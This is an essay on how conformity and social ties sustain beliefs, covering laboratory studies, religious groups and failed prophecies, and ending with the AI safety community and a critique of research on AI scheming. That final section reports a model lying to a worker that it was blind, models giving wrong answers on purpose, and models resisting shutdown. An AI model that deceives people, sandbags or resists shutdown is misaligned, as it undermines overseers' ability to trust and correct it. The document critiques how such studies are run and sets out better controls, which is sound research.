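Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that whether people conform less when accuracy matters more depends on the difficulty of the task. Participants had to identify or describe people they had seen, while two confederates gave wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 for being among the most accurate.

The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy. It increased conformity when the task was hard, and a second study found the same. The first study divided only 90 people among four conditions, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

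Both results make sense if people want to be right. A prize makes it easier for people who can see the answer to say it. But people who can't see it have good reason to rely on others, and they do so more when the stakes are high. High stakes may therefore fail to correct a group whose evidence is weak, because its members rely more on one another even though none of them knows much.

### Doubters who think they are alone

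Pluralistic ignorance, in which people mistake one another's insincere agreement for real belief, can keep even a large majority of doubters quiet. Suppose 16 of a group's 20 members doubt its main belief. Each doubter would gain 6 units from being honest but lose 1 unit for every believer they offend. All 20 profess the belief, so each doubter expects to offend 19 people and stays silent. If the doubters knew that only four people believed, all 16 would speak. If just one spoke up, the others would still expect to offend 18 people and would stay silent. A secret ballot would get them all to speak by revealing how few believers there are.

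A single dissenter can weaken the pressure to agree. When Asch gave participants one ally who answered correctly, they made a quarter as many mistakes as when they faced a unanimous majority. An ally shows both that the majority may be wrong and that someone can disagree with it.

Researchers have found pluralistic ignorance in real communities. Prentice and Miller (1993) found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought other students were. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did too. Those who learned the true figure became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. These studies concern attitudes, and mistakes about what neighbours think are easier for researchers to correct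 than mistakes about the world.

Insincere agreement can also persuade newcomers. Someone who joins the group of 20 hears every member profess the belief. If the newcomer treats each statement as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds in favour of the belief rise to more than 3,000 to 1, although most of the speakers doubt it. If newcomers persuaded this way replace the original doubters as they retire, everyone in the group may eventually hold the belief sincerely.

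### Enforcing a belief one does not hold

Besides staying silent, doubters sometimes criticise others who speak out. They may do so because silence does not prove loyalty. If everyone professes a belief, observers cannot tell who is sincere, and doubters may fear that others suspect them.

Suppose 10% of a group's members sincerely believe a claim and all of them criticise dissenters, while only 20% of the doubters do. An observer who sees someone criticise a dissenter should raise the probability that this person is sincere from 10% to 36%. That gives doubters a reason to criticise dissenters too. If 90% of doubters do so, the observer should raise the probability only to 11%. An observer who still takes criticism as a sign of sincerity will then think that almost everyone believes the claim.

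*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) describes experiments in which participants rated wines or an academic text after hearing other people's ratings. Those who had gone along with the group under pressure then publicly criticised the one person who had not. In another experiment, observers took such criticism as a sign that the critic really agreed with the group. The participants were strangers who had little to fear from one another, so the effect could be stronger among colleagues or friends.

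In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) simulated how enforcement of a belief can spread from a few fanatics to a population that overwhelmingly rejects it. It could spread when people responded only to their immediate neighbours, but not when everybody was in contact with everybody else. Among 1,000 people who all know one another, ten fanatics make up 1% of anyone's contacts, but someone with eight neighbours, four of whom are fanatics, faces pressure from half of them. If this person gives in and starts to enforce the belief, their other neighbours face more pressure.

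In the simulations, links between distant parts of the population hindered the spread of enforcement. If a person with eight neighbours, four of them enforcers, also knew eight outsiders who did not enforce the belief, the share of enforcers among their contacts would fall from a half to a quarter.

### When other people's denial is contagious

In the examples so far, doubters knew that they doubted. In the economist Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013), people can persuade themselves to ignore bad news, and have more reason to if the people around them do the same. Nobody in the model punishes dissent. Its main assumption is that people care about the hope and dread they feel while waiting for an outcome.

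In a simplified version, the members of a firm start out 90% confident that their project is sound. If everyone works on it, each member will eventually gain 100 if it is sound and lose 100 if it is not. A fifth of this result depends on the member's own work and the rest on everyone else's. Working costs each member 10. Members give their feelings about the future a weight of s, compared with the result itself. They then learn that the project is unsound.

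Suppose the others accept the news and stop working. A member who also accepts it stops and loses nothing. A member who denies it loses 10 by continuing to work, and later another 20 that depends on their own work. In the meantime, this member enjoys the hope of gaining 100. Denial is therefore attractive if s is above 0.3, because 100s is then greater than 30.

If the others deny the news, a member who accepts it still expects to lose 80 because of them, and dreads that loss in the meantime. A member who denies it avoids that dread and gains hope, each worth 80s. The hope is lower than before because people who know that their firm ignores bad news cannot treat the absence of bad news as a good sign, so their credence stays at 0.9. Denial still costs an extra 30, so it is attractive if 160s is greater than 30, which only requires s to be above about 0.19.

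A member with an s of 0.25 therefore faces the facts when colleagues do and denies them when colleagues do. A firm full of such people could settle into either state with exactly the same evidence. In this version, there is a range of s in which both states are stable if:

share of the result that depends on others × loss if the project is unsound > initial chance that it is unsound × difference between the good and bad results

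In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 100 = 80 and the right side is 0.1 × 200 = 20. If only a tenth of the result depended on other people, the left side would be 10 and the condition would fail. Shared denial is thus most likely among people who depend heavily on one another, started out confident, and would suffer badly from one another's mistakes. Colleagues' overconfidence gives a member an extra reason for denial only if it harms that member.

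The model can also explain why groups silence critics. A critic reminds people of news they are trying to ignore, so those people may want to punish the critic even if they would have welcomed free discussion before the news arrived. Bénabou applies the model to companies and financial markets that disregarded warnings. These cases fit the model, but some people may have understood the warnings and stayed silent to protect their pay, as in the inequality about speaking up.

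### When people resist the group

People do not always defer to a crowd, even when they should. In *They don't Know Better than I do*, Yonah and Kessler (2021) showed participants a cloud of dots and asked whether it was drifting left or right. In the first experiment, individuals were right about two-thirds of the time, while a majority of 20 people would have been right 91% of the time. On a final question, which carried a $2 bonus in most of the experiments, participants could either watch the dots or see how other people had answered.

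Over five experiments, 64% of people chose to watch the dots themselves rather than look at others' answers. In the experiments that tested both choices, 78% of those who watched were right, compared with 96% of those who looked at others' answers. Those who chose to watch were more confident but no better at the task. Even when the practice dots moved completely at random, 45% still chose to watch. Their choice was understandable, because nobody had told them during practice which answers were correct, so they had no proof that the crowd was reliable. It also fits the cascade experiments, in which people followed others too little when they had nothing to fear from disagreeing.

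Pressure to conform does not always make a group less accurate either. In *Conformity and Group Performance* (Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2023), groups of three chose between two buttons by majority vote for 100 rounds. After each round, participants saw what both buttons would have paid. In half of the groups, anyone in the minority lost two points and the others gained one. One button was better for the first 60 rounds, and the other for the last 40.

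| | Better choices in rounds 1–60 | Better choices in rounds 61–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with a penalty for dissent | 79% | 37% |
| Groups without a penalty | 69% | 54% |
| People playing alone | 63% | 54% |

While the better button stayed the same, the groups with the penalty did at least as well as those without it, though their apparent lead could have been chance. After the buttons changed, the groups with the penalty did much worse, although they received new evidence in every round. Just after the change, someone in the minority was more than 60% likely to be right, but members of these groups still tended to switch to the majority's side.

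The penalty made dissenting alone a poor choice in any single round. If the other two members agreed on the worse button, the third could not change the result and would lose two points for disagreeing. The better button was worth only 2.4 points more per round on average, and a member could gain this only if someone else changed sides too.

Groups can also reduce the pressure to agree by discussing their views openly. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017), a review of research on group decisions, reports that open discussion in small groups makes very good use of what the members know, provided they have enough time. Arguing lets people examine the evidence behind each opinion, and a good argument generally persuades them more than a confident tone. But discussion can only work this way if doubters give their reasons, and the social consequences of disagreeing may keep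 them from doing so.

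## Religious and apocalyptic groups: recruitment through friends and failed predictions

Religious groups show how social ties affect belief when people have much more to lose than in laboratory groups, which last an hour or two and don't require anyone to give up a job or a marriage. Sociologists have recorded who recruited whom into several religious groups. A few groups have also predicted that the world would end on a particular date, so anyone could check whether they were right.

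### Joining one's friends

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Its members were early American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. A missionary whom Lofland and Stark call Miss Lee arrived in 1959, and by mid-1963 the group had 21 converts.

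Miss Lee first converted Bertha, then Bertha's neighbours Minnie Mae and Alice, Alice's husband Merwin, and Merwin's workmate Elmer. Several people grew attached to members while still finding the doctrine hard to believe. Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion was, in a manner of speaking, "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends."

Most converts had nobody close to them who knew what was happening and might have objected. One exception was a newly married student who was drawn to the group but whose wife was embarrassed by it. One night he tearfully announced that he was leaving. He still thought the message was probably true, and stopped believing it only months later.

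Lofland and Stark listed seven conditions for a full conversion. The person had to feel lasting tension, see problems in religious terms, be looking for a religion and have reached a turning point in life. They also needed a bond with a member, weak ties to outsiders and intensive contact with the group. All 15 converts for whom Lofland and Stark had full information met all seven. In *Networks and Religion*, a review of research on the subject, Everton simplifies the finding to say that people who joined tended to have stronger ties to members than to nonmembers.

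Stark and Bainbridge reported in 1980 that about one in a thousand cold calls by Mormon missionaries led to a conversion, compared with about half of the first meetings held in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. Some of this gap must come from who attended, since a person who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is already more interested than most people who answer the door. Friendship often came well before any such meeting. *networks and religion ties that bind* (2014) describes advice to Mormons to befriend outsiders first and bring up their religion only later.

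Stark and Bainbridge also studied who left a group that expected the world to end soon. Everton reports that 14% of the leaders' close relatives quit, compared with 25% of those related only to the leaders' relatives and two-thirds of those with no family in the group. Members with family in the group were more likely to stay, but we can't tell from these figures whether relatives kept one another convinced or merely made it painful to leave.

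### Problems with the rule about ties

In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model's seven conditions on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement that Snow observed as a participant for a year and a half. They read 504 testimonies in its newspaper and found that 82% of these converts had joined through someone they already knew.

That figure alone does not show that friends are persuasive. If members approach 900 friends and 100 strangers, and 1% of each group joins, nine of the ten recruits will be friends even though friendship made no difference. The Mormon figures are more informative because they compare success rates.

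Most of the other conditions had little support. Of the Nichiren Shoshu converts, 78% had not been looking for a religion. Nearly half recalled problems with other people before they joined, but in a 1957 survey about 41% of American adults reported trouble in their marriages alone. Converts also learn to describe their earlier lives as troubled, so their memories are poor evidence of what led them to join. Their ties outside the movement were not weak either. The movement encouraged members to maintain their friendships, since any friend might become a convert.

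*What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten such studies. Bonds with members mattered in eight groups, and weak outside ties mattered in six, mainly groups that outsiders looked down on and that demanded a new way of life. So outside friends seem to hold people back mostly when they disapprove, and a friend who approves, or is already half-converted, may make joining easier.

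Religious groups do not always recruit through friends. The Hare Krishnas required members to cut their outside ties, which left members with few outside friends to recruit. Lewis (2014) argues in *Sects & Stats* that converts do not always first meet a movement through social networks, and that the main route into a movement can change as it develops.

Researchers have mostly asked whether a convert knew a member, and have seldom mapped who knew whom in a whole group, as both Everton and Times and Seasons' *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* (2022) point out. These studies therefore can't test the parts of the models in earlier sections that concern clusters, central people or the number of links between communities.

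### Berger on everyday conversation

People can join a group without being convinced of what it teaches. Greil and Rudy cite a study of a UFO group whose active members had persistent doubts, and another suggesting that people could commit to the Hare Krishna movement before they understood its ideas.

In *The Sacred Canopy* (1967), the sociologist Peter Berger argued that a picture of the world feels real only while the people around a believer treat it as obvious. They do this mostly in passing. A family that thanks God for a safe journey reinforces the belief that God protects travellers without anyone raising the question. Berger called the people and institutions that provide this support a plausibility structure. Someone who shares the majority's religion gets this support almost everywhere, while a member of a small sect gets it only from other members.

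Miss Lee's group fits this description. Its members attributed the weather, world news and their own moods to good and evil spirits. Her first five converts professed the belief for many months but devoted themselves to it only after Miss Lee moved into Alice and Merwin's house and they saw her every day. The student's belief faded once he stopped seeing members, as Berger would expect. But daily contact also makes it harder to disappoint people, so devotion to the group is not a reliable measure of conviction.

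Berger also expected religion to weaken in modern societies, where believers keep meeting people who disagree with them, but he had withdrawn that prediction by the end of the 1990s. It may have been too simple, since regular contact with fellow believers may be enough to sustain people's faith even when they constantly hear disagreement. In the mid-1990s, for example, active American Jehovah's Witnesses spent about 17 hours a month on missionary work, mostly among people who did not share their faith, according to *Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly* (Stark and Iannaccone, 1997). They also attended several meetings a week with other Witnesses.

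### The flood of December 1954

Everyday events seldom test the beliefs that Berger had in mind. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter wanted to know what company could do for a belief that events had plainly refuted. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they argued that believers would keep such a belief, and try harder to convert others, under five conditions:

1. They hold the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what they do.
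2. They have done something for it that is hard to undo, such as giving up a job.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and the believers recognise this.
5. They have social support from fellow believers.

When a belief is refuted, people who are convinced of it and have made sacrifices for it struggle both to keep it and to give it up. Festinger called the resulting discomfort cognitive dissonance. He and his colleagues thought that an isolated believer would usually give in to the evidence, while believers who supported one another could hold out. They also thought each new convert would reassure the group that it had been right.

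They studied a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who wrote down messages she believed came from aliens. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Charles Laughead, a physician, lost his job for promoting the prophecy. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

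No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now telephoned them. Festinger and his colleagues presented this as a sudden eagerness to win converts. They also reported that followers who had waited together mostly kept their faith, while most of those who had spent the day apart from other believers lost some or all of it. This comparison was their most direct evidence for the fifth condition, but it was weak because the most committed followers were also the most likely to be in Martin's house that night.

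### What the researchers' notes contain

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) checked the book against UFO magazines of the time and the researchers' notes, which had recently become available in Festinger's papers.

The group had sought converts for months before the predicted flood. In April 1954 Martin recorded messages from aliens telling her to spread the news. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that apparently nobody had published Laughead's August letter about the prophecy, but a magazine printed it in September and a second letter in October. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken noted that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing." According to other notes, members worked hard to persuade five teenage boys that they were among the few the aliens would save.

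The book also judges similar events by different standards. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. On 18 December, after the saucers had once failed to arrive as predicted, she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant. The book treats the salesman's visit as part of a quiet period and the sergeant's as active recruiting.

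The observers interfered too. Martin's followers believed that Riecken had special spiritual importance and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to appear, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed and, when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, explained why he could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

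Another observer, Liz Williams, had joined the group with an invented story about dreaming that a shining man rescued her from a flood. Martin took her story and a second observer's as independent confirmation of the prophecy. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group. The people studying the group therefore provided some of the social support that was supposed to explain the members' persistence.

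The persistence was also brief. On Christmas Day an observer saw no one leading the group or recruiting, and the group soon scattered. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Within two years she was telling a newspaper that nobody could know when a catastrophe would come. Kelly found no mention of the prediction, or of the message that had explained its failure, in 24 volumes of her later teachings.

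### How much Kelly has refuted

Kelly's evidence is strongest on recruitment before the predicted date. The argument in *When Prophecy Fails* depends on the group having recruited little before the date and much more afterward, but the researchers' own notes show that it was already recruiting. Given that earlier recruitment, a few days of calls to newspapers that had been mocking the group are poor evidence of a new urge to convert people.

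The evidence that members abandoned the belief is more mixed. Martin claimed she had never expected a physical rescue, rather than simply admitting a mistake. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted up instead of their bodies, and Kelly found no record that he or his wife Lillian formally recanted. In May 1955 the Laugheads waited for another saucer, though on the word of a different medium. The group also broke up while the police were threatening Martin and a court was examining Laughead's sanity, so nobody can tell how long it would otherwise have lasted. Festinger and his colleagues thought it might have grown, but they had no evidence of lasting belief to support this.

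The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was rather narrow, because Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prediction failed. Gulyas also thinks the study's flaws weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. Kelly had already argued that the failed flood prediction did not test belief in UFOs. Festinger and his colleagues expected disappointed followers of a Christian prophet to give up only the prophet's own claims, not Christianity. By that standard, Martin's group did give up the beliefs that the prediction tested.

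Kelly goes further and concludes that the psychologists deliberately misled their readers. The notes show that the psychologists had seen members recruiting before the predicted date and that they left much of their own influence on the group out of their account. Notes like these are weaker evidence that they disbelieved their own conclusion.

### Other dates that passed

Later researchers mostly failed to find the burst of recruiting. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group that had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. Kelly cites the study as evidence against both lasting conviction and recruiting. Hardyck and Braden's own account was more mixed, since members came out saying God had been testing them but did not try to convert anyone. Hardyck and Braden suggested that a close group that outsiders had not mocked might not much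 need converts. If so, strong social support would make recruiting less likely.

Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, studied a Baha'i sect whose members entered fallout shelters on 29 April 1980, expecting a third of the world's population to die within the first hour. Kelly reports that the failed prediction left the sect smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic, although it survived and made more predictions.

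The best figures come from the Jehovah's Witnesses, many of whom expected the world to end in 1975. The leadership never made this an official teaching. Stark and Iannaccone give these numbers for the United States:

| Year | Change in active members | Baptisms | Missionary hours per active member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | +5.1% | 55,775 | 179 |
| 1974 | +15.2% | 71,300 | 197 |
| 1975 | +5.6% | 81,588 | 174 |
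| 1976 | +1.8% | 43,900 | 156 |
| 1977 | −2.6% | 27,995 | 143 |
| 1978 | −3.1% | 20,471 | 140 |
| 1980 | +4.2% | 27,811 | 150 |
| 1984 | +5.3% | 35,618 | 177 |

Members worked hardest to convert others before the date and did less afterwards, the opposite of what *When Prophecy Fails* would predict. Yet most of them stayed, and growth soon resumed. Worldwide, the number of active members rose from 2.2 million in 1980 to almost 5 million in 1995, so at least 56% of those active in 1995 had not been active in 1980. Much of the recovery therefore came from people who had never had to explain to themselves why nothing happened in 1975.

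### Reinterpretation and the groups nobody hears about

Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that members of these groups share a broad set of beliefs, rituals and friendships, and that outsiders are mistaken to think a prediction alone holds them together. When a prediction fails, members usually decide that it came true invisibly, and they gather to renew their ties.

In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a holy child called Shiloh. Several doctors confirmed the pregnancy, but no child came and she died soon afterwards. Her follower George Turner said that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of her followers stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820. When that prediction failed, he lost his credibility, and a rival, John Wroe, gained support by teaching that Shiloh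 would return after a period of testing of no fixed length.

Melton concludes that such trials tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) disputes this, arguing that scholars hear mostly about the groups that survive. Suppose 100 groups make a dated prediction that fails, and 70 of them dissolve. If scholars learn of nine in ten survivors but only one in ten of the groups that dissolved, they will know of 27 survivors and 7 dissolved groups. They would conclude that 79% of groups survive, when the true figure is 30%.

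Kelly also finds that some groups cited as survivors did not last. Of the five that Melton cites, two fell apart at once, one lost many members and one left no verifiable trace. Even in the published case studies, the most common outcome was that the group ended. We still can't calculate a reliable survival rate, because nobody has a full list of groups that set dates.

Groups that took their predictions from an accepted source such as the Bible did better in Kelly's review than those that relied on a leader's revelations. This makes sense if members can blame the calculation and still trust the source. Suppose two believers are each 95% sure of their source. One thinks that dates calculated from a true Bible would still be wrong half the time, while the other thinks that genuine messages from aliens would be wrong only once in fifty. After one failed prediction, the first believer's confidence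 in the Bible falls to 90%, and the second's confidence in the aliens falls to 28%.

### Whether lasting groups avoid claims that people can check

Fellow believers can easily outweigh weak evidence. In the earlier example of the remedy, ten friends who seemed to judge independently multiplied the odds by 58. But if a true prophecy of a flood had only one chance in a thousand of failing, a dry morning would divide the odds by 1,000. A follower who began at even odds, heard from ten such friends and then saw the dry morning would end with a credence of about 0.05.

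Fellow believers can still help such a person by supplying a different claim. If the group's light stopped the flood, a dry morning is to be expected and no longer counts against the prophet. As with failed rituals, a careful reasoner would distrust an excuse found only afterwards. In these cases, beliefs that events hardly test, such as the belief that aliens are watching, often outlive a failed prediction. There is much less evidence that groups go on believing the original prediction for long.

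Stark and Iannaccone propose that new religious movements do better if their doctrines are "non-empirical", meaning that events cannot refute them. The history of Jehovah's Witnesses seems to fit. Their leaders set several dates between 1914 and 1940, stopped naming specific dates after 1942, and in 1995 reinterpreted a teaching about the world's last generation so that it no longer limited when the end might come. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, objects that the Witnesses do not regard prophecy as prediction that can fail, and attributes their changing dates more to new readings of biblical chronology. Both explanations could be partly right, since the Witnesses have good reason to reread the chronology when a date passes.

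But the Witnesses' retreat from dates does not show that vagueness made the movement last. It grew quickly for decades while some of its dates were failing, and Stark and Iannaccone also credit its strict rules and enormous volunteer effort. Vagueness does not guarantee survival either. Local flying saucer clubs of the 1950s held beliefs that were hard to refute, yet Kelly quotes a historian who found that some lasted only a few months, amid quarrels over personalities and status.

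A predicted date can also attract people before it passes. In 1974 and 1975 the American Witnesses baptised about 41,000 more people than they would have at the 1973 rate. Over the next three years they baptised about 75,000 fewer than they would have at that rate. The 1973 rate may have been high because people already expected the end, so the true loss could be smaller.

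## Beliefs about advanced AI

Nobody yet knows who is right about advanced AI, so researchers can't start from a known error and ask what sustained it, as they can with a failed prophecy. Still, critics have accused people who fear an AI catastrophe, people who dismiss that fear and people who work for AI companies of believing whatever those around them believe.

People disagree about what AI systems will be able to do and how soon. They also disagree about whether humans could lose control of very capable systems, perhaps resulting in human extinction. Someone can expect rapid progress without expecting a catastrophe. Evidence about what AI systems can do also appears much more often than evidence about whether people could lose control of them.

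### A close-knit field

Since the early 2000s, people who fear such a catastrophe have set up web forums, career-advice services, forecasting projects and research prizes devoted to AI safety, the effort to prevent AI from doing serious harm. Many of them became involved through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time.

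Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how far work, money and private life overlap in AI safety. Much of the funding comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI, and is Transformer's main funder. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have close friends and partners at the AI companies. Many publish first on the web forum LessWrong. Researchers can join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, only if existing members trust them; a job in the field is not enough.

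If funders and forum members prefer newcomers who share their views, the field could become more unanimous without anyone changing their mind, as in Akerlof and Michaillat's model. But Transformer does not measure this preference, and friendship alone does not prove it. Members also criticise one another in public. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) "misguided". He attributes that enthusiasm to the opinions of grantmakers and of leaders at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

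The field also had reasons to develop outside universities. Until recently most academics dismissed its concerns as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Peer review is slow, and some overworked reviewers in computer science have ChatGPT do it for them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time for research on the newest models. These are good reasons to publish quickly. Krueger has also heard a less justifiable reason from researchers outside universities, that everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

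### Doubts from a forecaster

Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10%. Sempere distrusted estimates of 80% or more, partly because a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put as much effort into arguments against. People who find the case absurd usually go and do something else, as in Trammell's account of how sceptics drop out of long arguments.

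People have argued about AI risk for decades, so an important objection is less likely to have gone unnoticed than it was in the first few years of the debate. But this is reassuring only to the extent that critics have put effort into their objections, since an objection made in passing is seldom as strong as one developed over years.

Sempere also noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often come to think AI is more dangerous, and took this as a sign of social pressure. Social pressure could be the cause, but newcomers also have more time there to think about the arguments, and better-informed people to discuss them with. Outside the Bay Area, people may feel pressure in the opposite direction, because the idea that machines could kill everyone sounds like science fiction. Some people presumably move because they have already started to worry. To separate these explanations, researchers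 would have to compare people who moved with similar people who studied the same arguments at home.

### The comparison with talking apes

Some of the strongest criticism concerns the field's experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examines research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts to teach language to apes.

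In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers in this field often lived with their animals and wrote down whatever impressed them most, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped for success, filmed another chimpanzee's sessions and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting the animal without realising it. Terrace published the negative results, and funders withdrew.

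Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire an online worker to pass a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and browsed the web for the model. In another study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions.

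Better control conditions could settle some of these doubts. In some tests, a model is told both to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working, which looks like an attempt to survive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest also giving the model a harmless conflict of the same form, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert along with information that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its behaviour in the shutdown test is not evidence of a wish to survive.

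They also point out that most of the papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that expects very powerful AI soon, and they see a constant risk of "groupthink" there. They do not rule out scheming, and they ask for better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

Some of the criticised studies do not need a control group. If a company claims that its model never breaks a rule, one clear violation refutes the claim. Researchers need controls when they want to know how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, or why it did. The complaint that researchers describe models in human terms is weaker. A model that is only playing a dishonest assistant can still do real damage if it controls someone's bank account.

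Animal researchers have also made the opposite mistake. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* recounts that scientists long denied animals complex minds for fear of treating them as human, and that later research found sophisticated thinking in crows, parrots and octopuses. So the comparison with apes gives no reason to expect that AI researchers are overestimating AI rather than underestimating it.

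### What sceptics know of the arguments

People who worry about AI often say that sceptics have not studied the arguments. Field (2025) tested this claim in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. They rated how well they knew certain terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

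Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The survey gives this only modest support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

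The same correlation would appear if people who found the first arguments unconvincing had stopped reading, whether or not the arguments were sound. The worried experts also knew slightly less than the others about some standard ideas in machine learning.

In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and after reading. One text was an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. The others warned about dangerous technology and included a passage on AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Opinions hardly changed, and Field could not show that any text had an effect. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one would expect the warnings to have had some effect, though reading for under five minutes is a weak test.

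The sceptics were also less dismissive than they are usually portrayed. About 77% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people generally overstated those risks.

### Two fields that seldom write together

Many of AI safety's critics work in AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias in hiring and lending. Some argue that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, measures how separate the two fields are by tracing which researchers wrote papers together. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field.

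They also measured how many pairs of safety and ethics researchers were linked by a chain of at most five collaborations. About 17% were, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random in the same network. So the two fields are divided, but on this measure the division is not enormous.

Links between safety and ethics researchers seem to depend on a few people, mostly because a few authors in the network collaborate with a great many others. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two groups, but the figure was already 53% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

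Roytburg and Miller accept that joint authorship does not measure intellectual influence. An ethics researcher may read safety papers every week and never write one. People also tend to write papers with those who share their methods. Few heart surgeons, for example, probably write papers with psychiatrists. The co-authorship network does show that members of both fields mostly work with people like themselves. If isolation is a reason to distrust the worried researchers, it is also a reason to distrust many of their critics.

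### Why an AI company's staff expect more

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the responding staff, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the responding staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

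The two groups differed mainly in what they expected AI to become. They had similar views of what it could already do, and in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more people to lose their jobs.

Influence is one possible explanation. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads the staff by writing essays and long memos and by speaking to the whole company twice a month. Amodei resembles the hub of a star network. If most employees formed their expectations from these talks, their 1,334 opinions would amount to far fewer independent ones.

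Employees may also have held these views before they arrived. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity, and someone who thinks AI will soon stop improving has little reason to apply. In odds, 91% is about 10 to 1 and 39% is about 0.64 to 1, so if nobody changed their mind after joining, people who expected a Nobel-level discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to join as people who did not. But Anthropic recruits mainly from people who know something about AI, and if 70% of them already expected such a discovery, a fourfold difference would be enough.

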